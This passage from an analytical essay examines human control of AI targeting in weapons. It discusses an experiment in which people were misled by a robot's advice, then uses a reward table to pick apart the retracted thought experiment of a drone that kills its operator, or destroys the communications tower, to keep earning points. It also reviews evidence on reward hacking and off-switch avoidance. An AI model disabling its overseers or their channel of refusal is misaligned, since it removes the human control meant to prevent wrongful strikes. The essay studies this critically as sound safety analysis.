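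*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw images of targets marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

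Participants in the experiment could not look at the image again, so it measured how people weigh advice against an uncertain memory. Their situation was closer to the Patriot crew's than to that of an analyst who can consult files. The experiment also shows that a person's decision after seeing the machine's advice can be worse than the same person's decision before it. One easy precaution, then, is to have the approver record a judgment before seeing the machine's. None of these experiments tested whether this would help real operators under fire.

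### The drone that attacked its operator

In June 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force explained that his widely repeated story about a drone killing its operator was a thought experiment. He said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a test, in simulation or otherwise. He had told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, and the society's published summary presented it as a simulation.

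In the story, a drone earns points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator makes the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes says no, which keeps the drone from earning points, so it kills the operator. The trainers then deduct points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

This would raise the drone's score only if its approval gate worked in an unusual way. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator would refuse three of the strikes. The table shows how the drone's score would depend on what happens when it receives no response.

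| What the drone does | Silence means hold fire | Silence means fire |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator, with no penalty | 0 | 10 |
| Kills the operator, with a penalty of 50 | −50 | −40 |
| Destroys the tower | 0 | 10 |

Under management by consent, the drone needs the operator's approval to fire, so killing the operator would lose it all seven points it would have earned. The drone gains from killing the operator only under management by exception, where it can fire unless the operator objects, yet Hamilton described an operator who gives the final go-ahead. If the drone could fire despite a refusal, it would have no reason to attack anyone on its own side.

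The story also depends on several assumptions about reward and learning:

1. *The reward counts every destroyed site, whether or not the operator allowed the strike.* If only authorised strikes earned points, silencing the operator would gain nothing. Designers do make mistakes like this, but no theorem says they will.
2. *The learning algorithm treats a refusal as lost reward.* The formal results support this for some algorithms only, and in Langlois and Everitt's experiments two of the four left their off switch alone.
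3. *The algorithm credits an action with rewards that come several steps later.* Killing the operator earns nothing by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning does assign such credit, but MONA does not.
4. *The drone can discover the strategy.* A simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone can destroy, and would have to stop the refusals when it does. The drone would also have to try this during training, or plan well enough to work it out in advance.

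Experiments support the story's final twist better than the rest of it. Penalising one way round a check often leaves others open. For example, Saunders and colleagues' Atari agent found a second way to exploit its game after their software blocked the first. The formal results support the claim that if a designer makes all of these choices and the agent finds the strategy, training will favour it. They do not show that military developers make these choices, and requiring explicit approval for each strike would be enough to remove the incentive in the table.

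### Whether any weapon has learned from refusals

No public evidence shows that a weapon in service has changed its behaviour because operators refused its proposals. The Patriot's software applied fixed criteria, while its crews and their commanders had learned to trust it. Abraham describes Lavender as learning from data about known militants, but does not report that its training used officers' refusals. The language models in most of the experiments on coding agents are also not known to be used in such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that no frontier AI model is publicly known to operate within a US autonomous weapon system.

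This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since militaries keep most details of their software secret. US policy also does not rule it out. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data, but it does not specify whether those data may include operators' refusals. Developers must then retest the changed system to make sure its critical safety features still work. The Pentagon may not follow all its own rules, however. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its AI guidelines.

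A military could test whether operators' refusals had influenced a weapon by training two versions of its targeting software, one with the refusals and one without, and running both on the same recorded scenes. Independent reviewers would then judge every proposed target without knowing what the original operators had decided. If the version trained on refusals proposed fewer bad targets, it would have learned something useful from the operators. If it proposed as many bad targets, but more of them were the kind operators tend to miss, it would have learned to avoid refusals without choosing better targets. The military would need records of both the targets operators refused and those they allowed.
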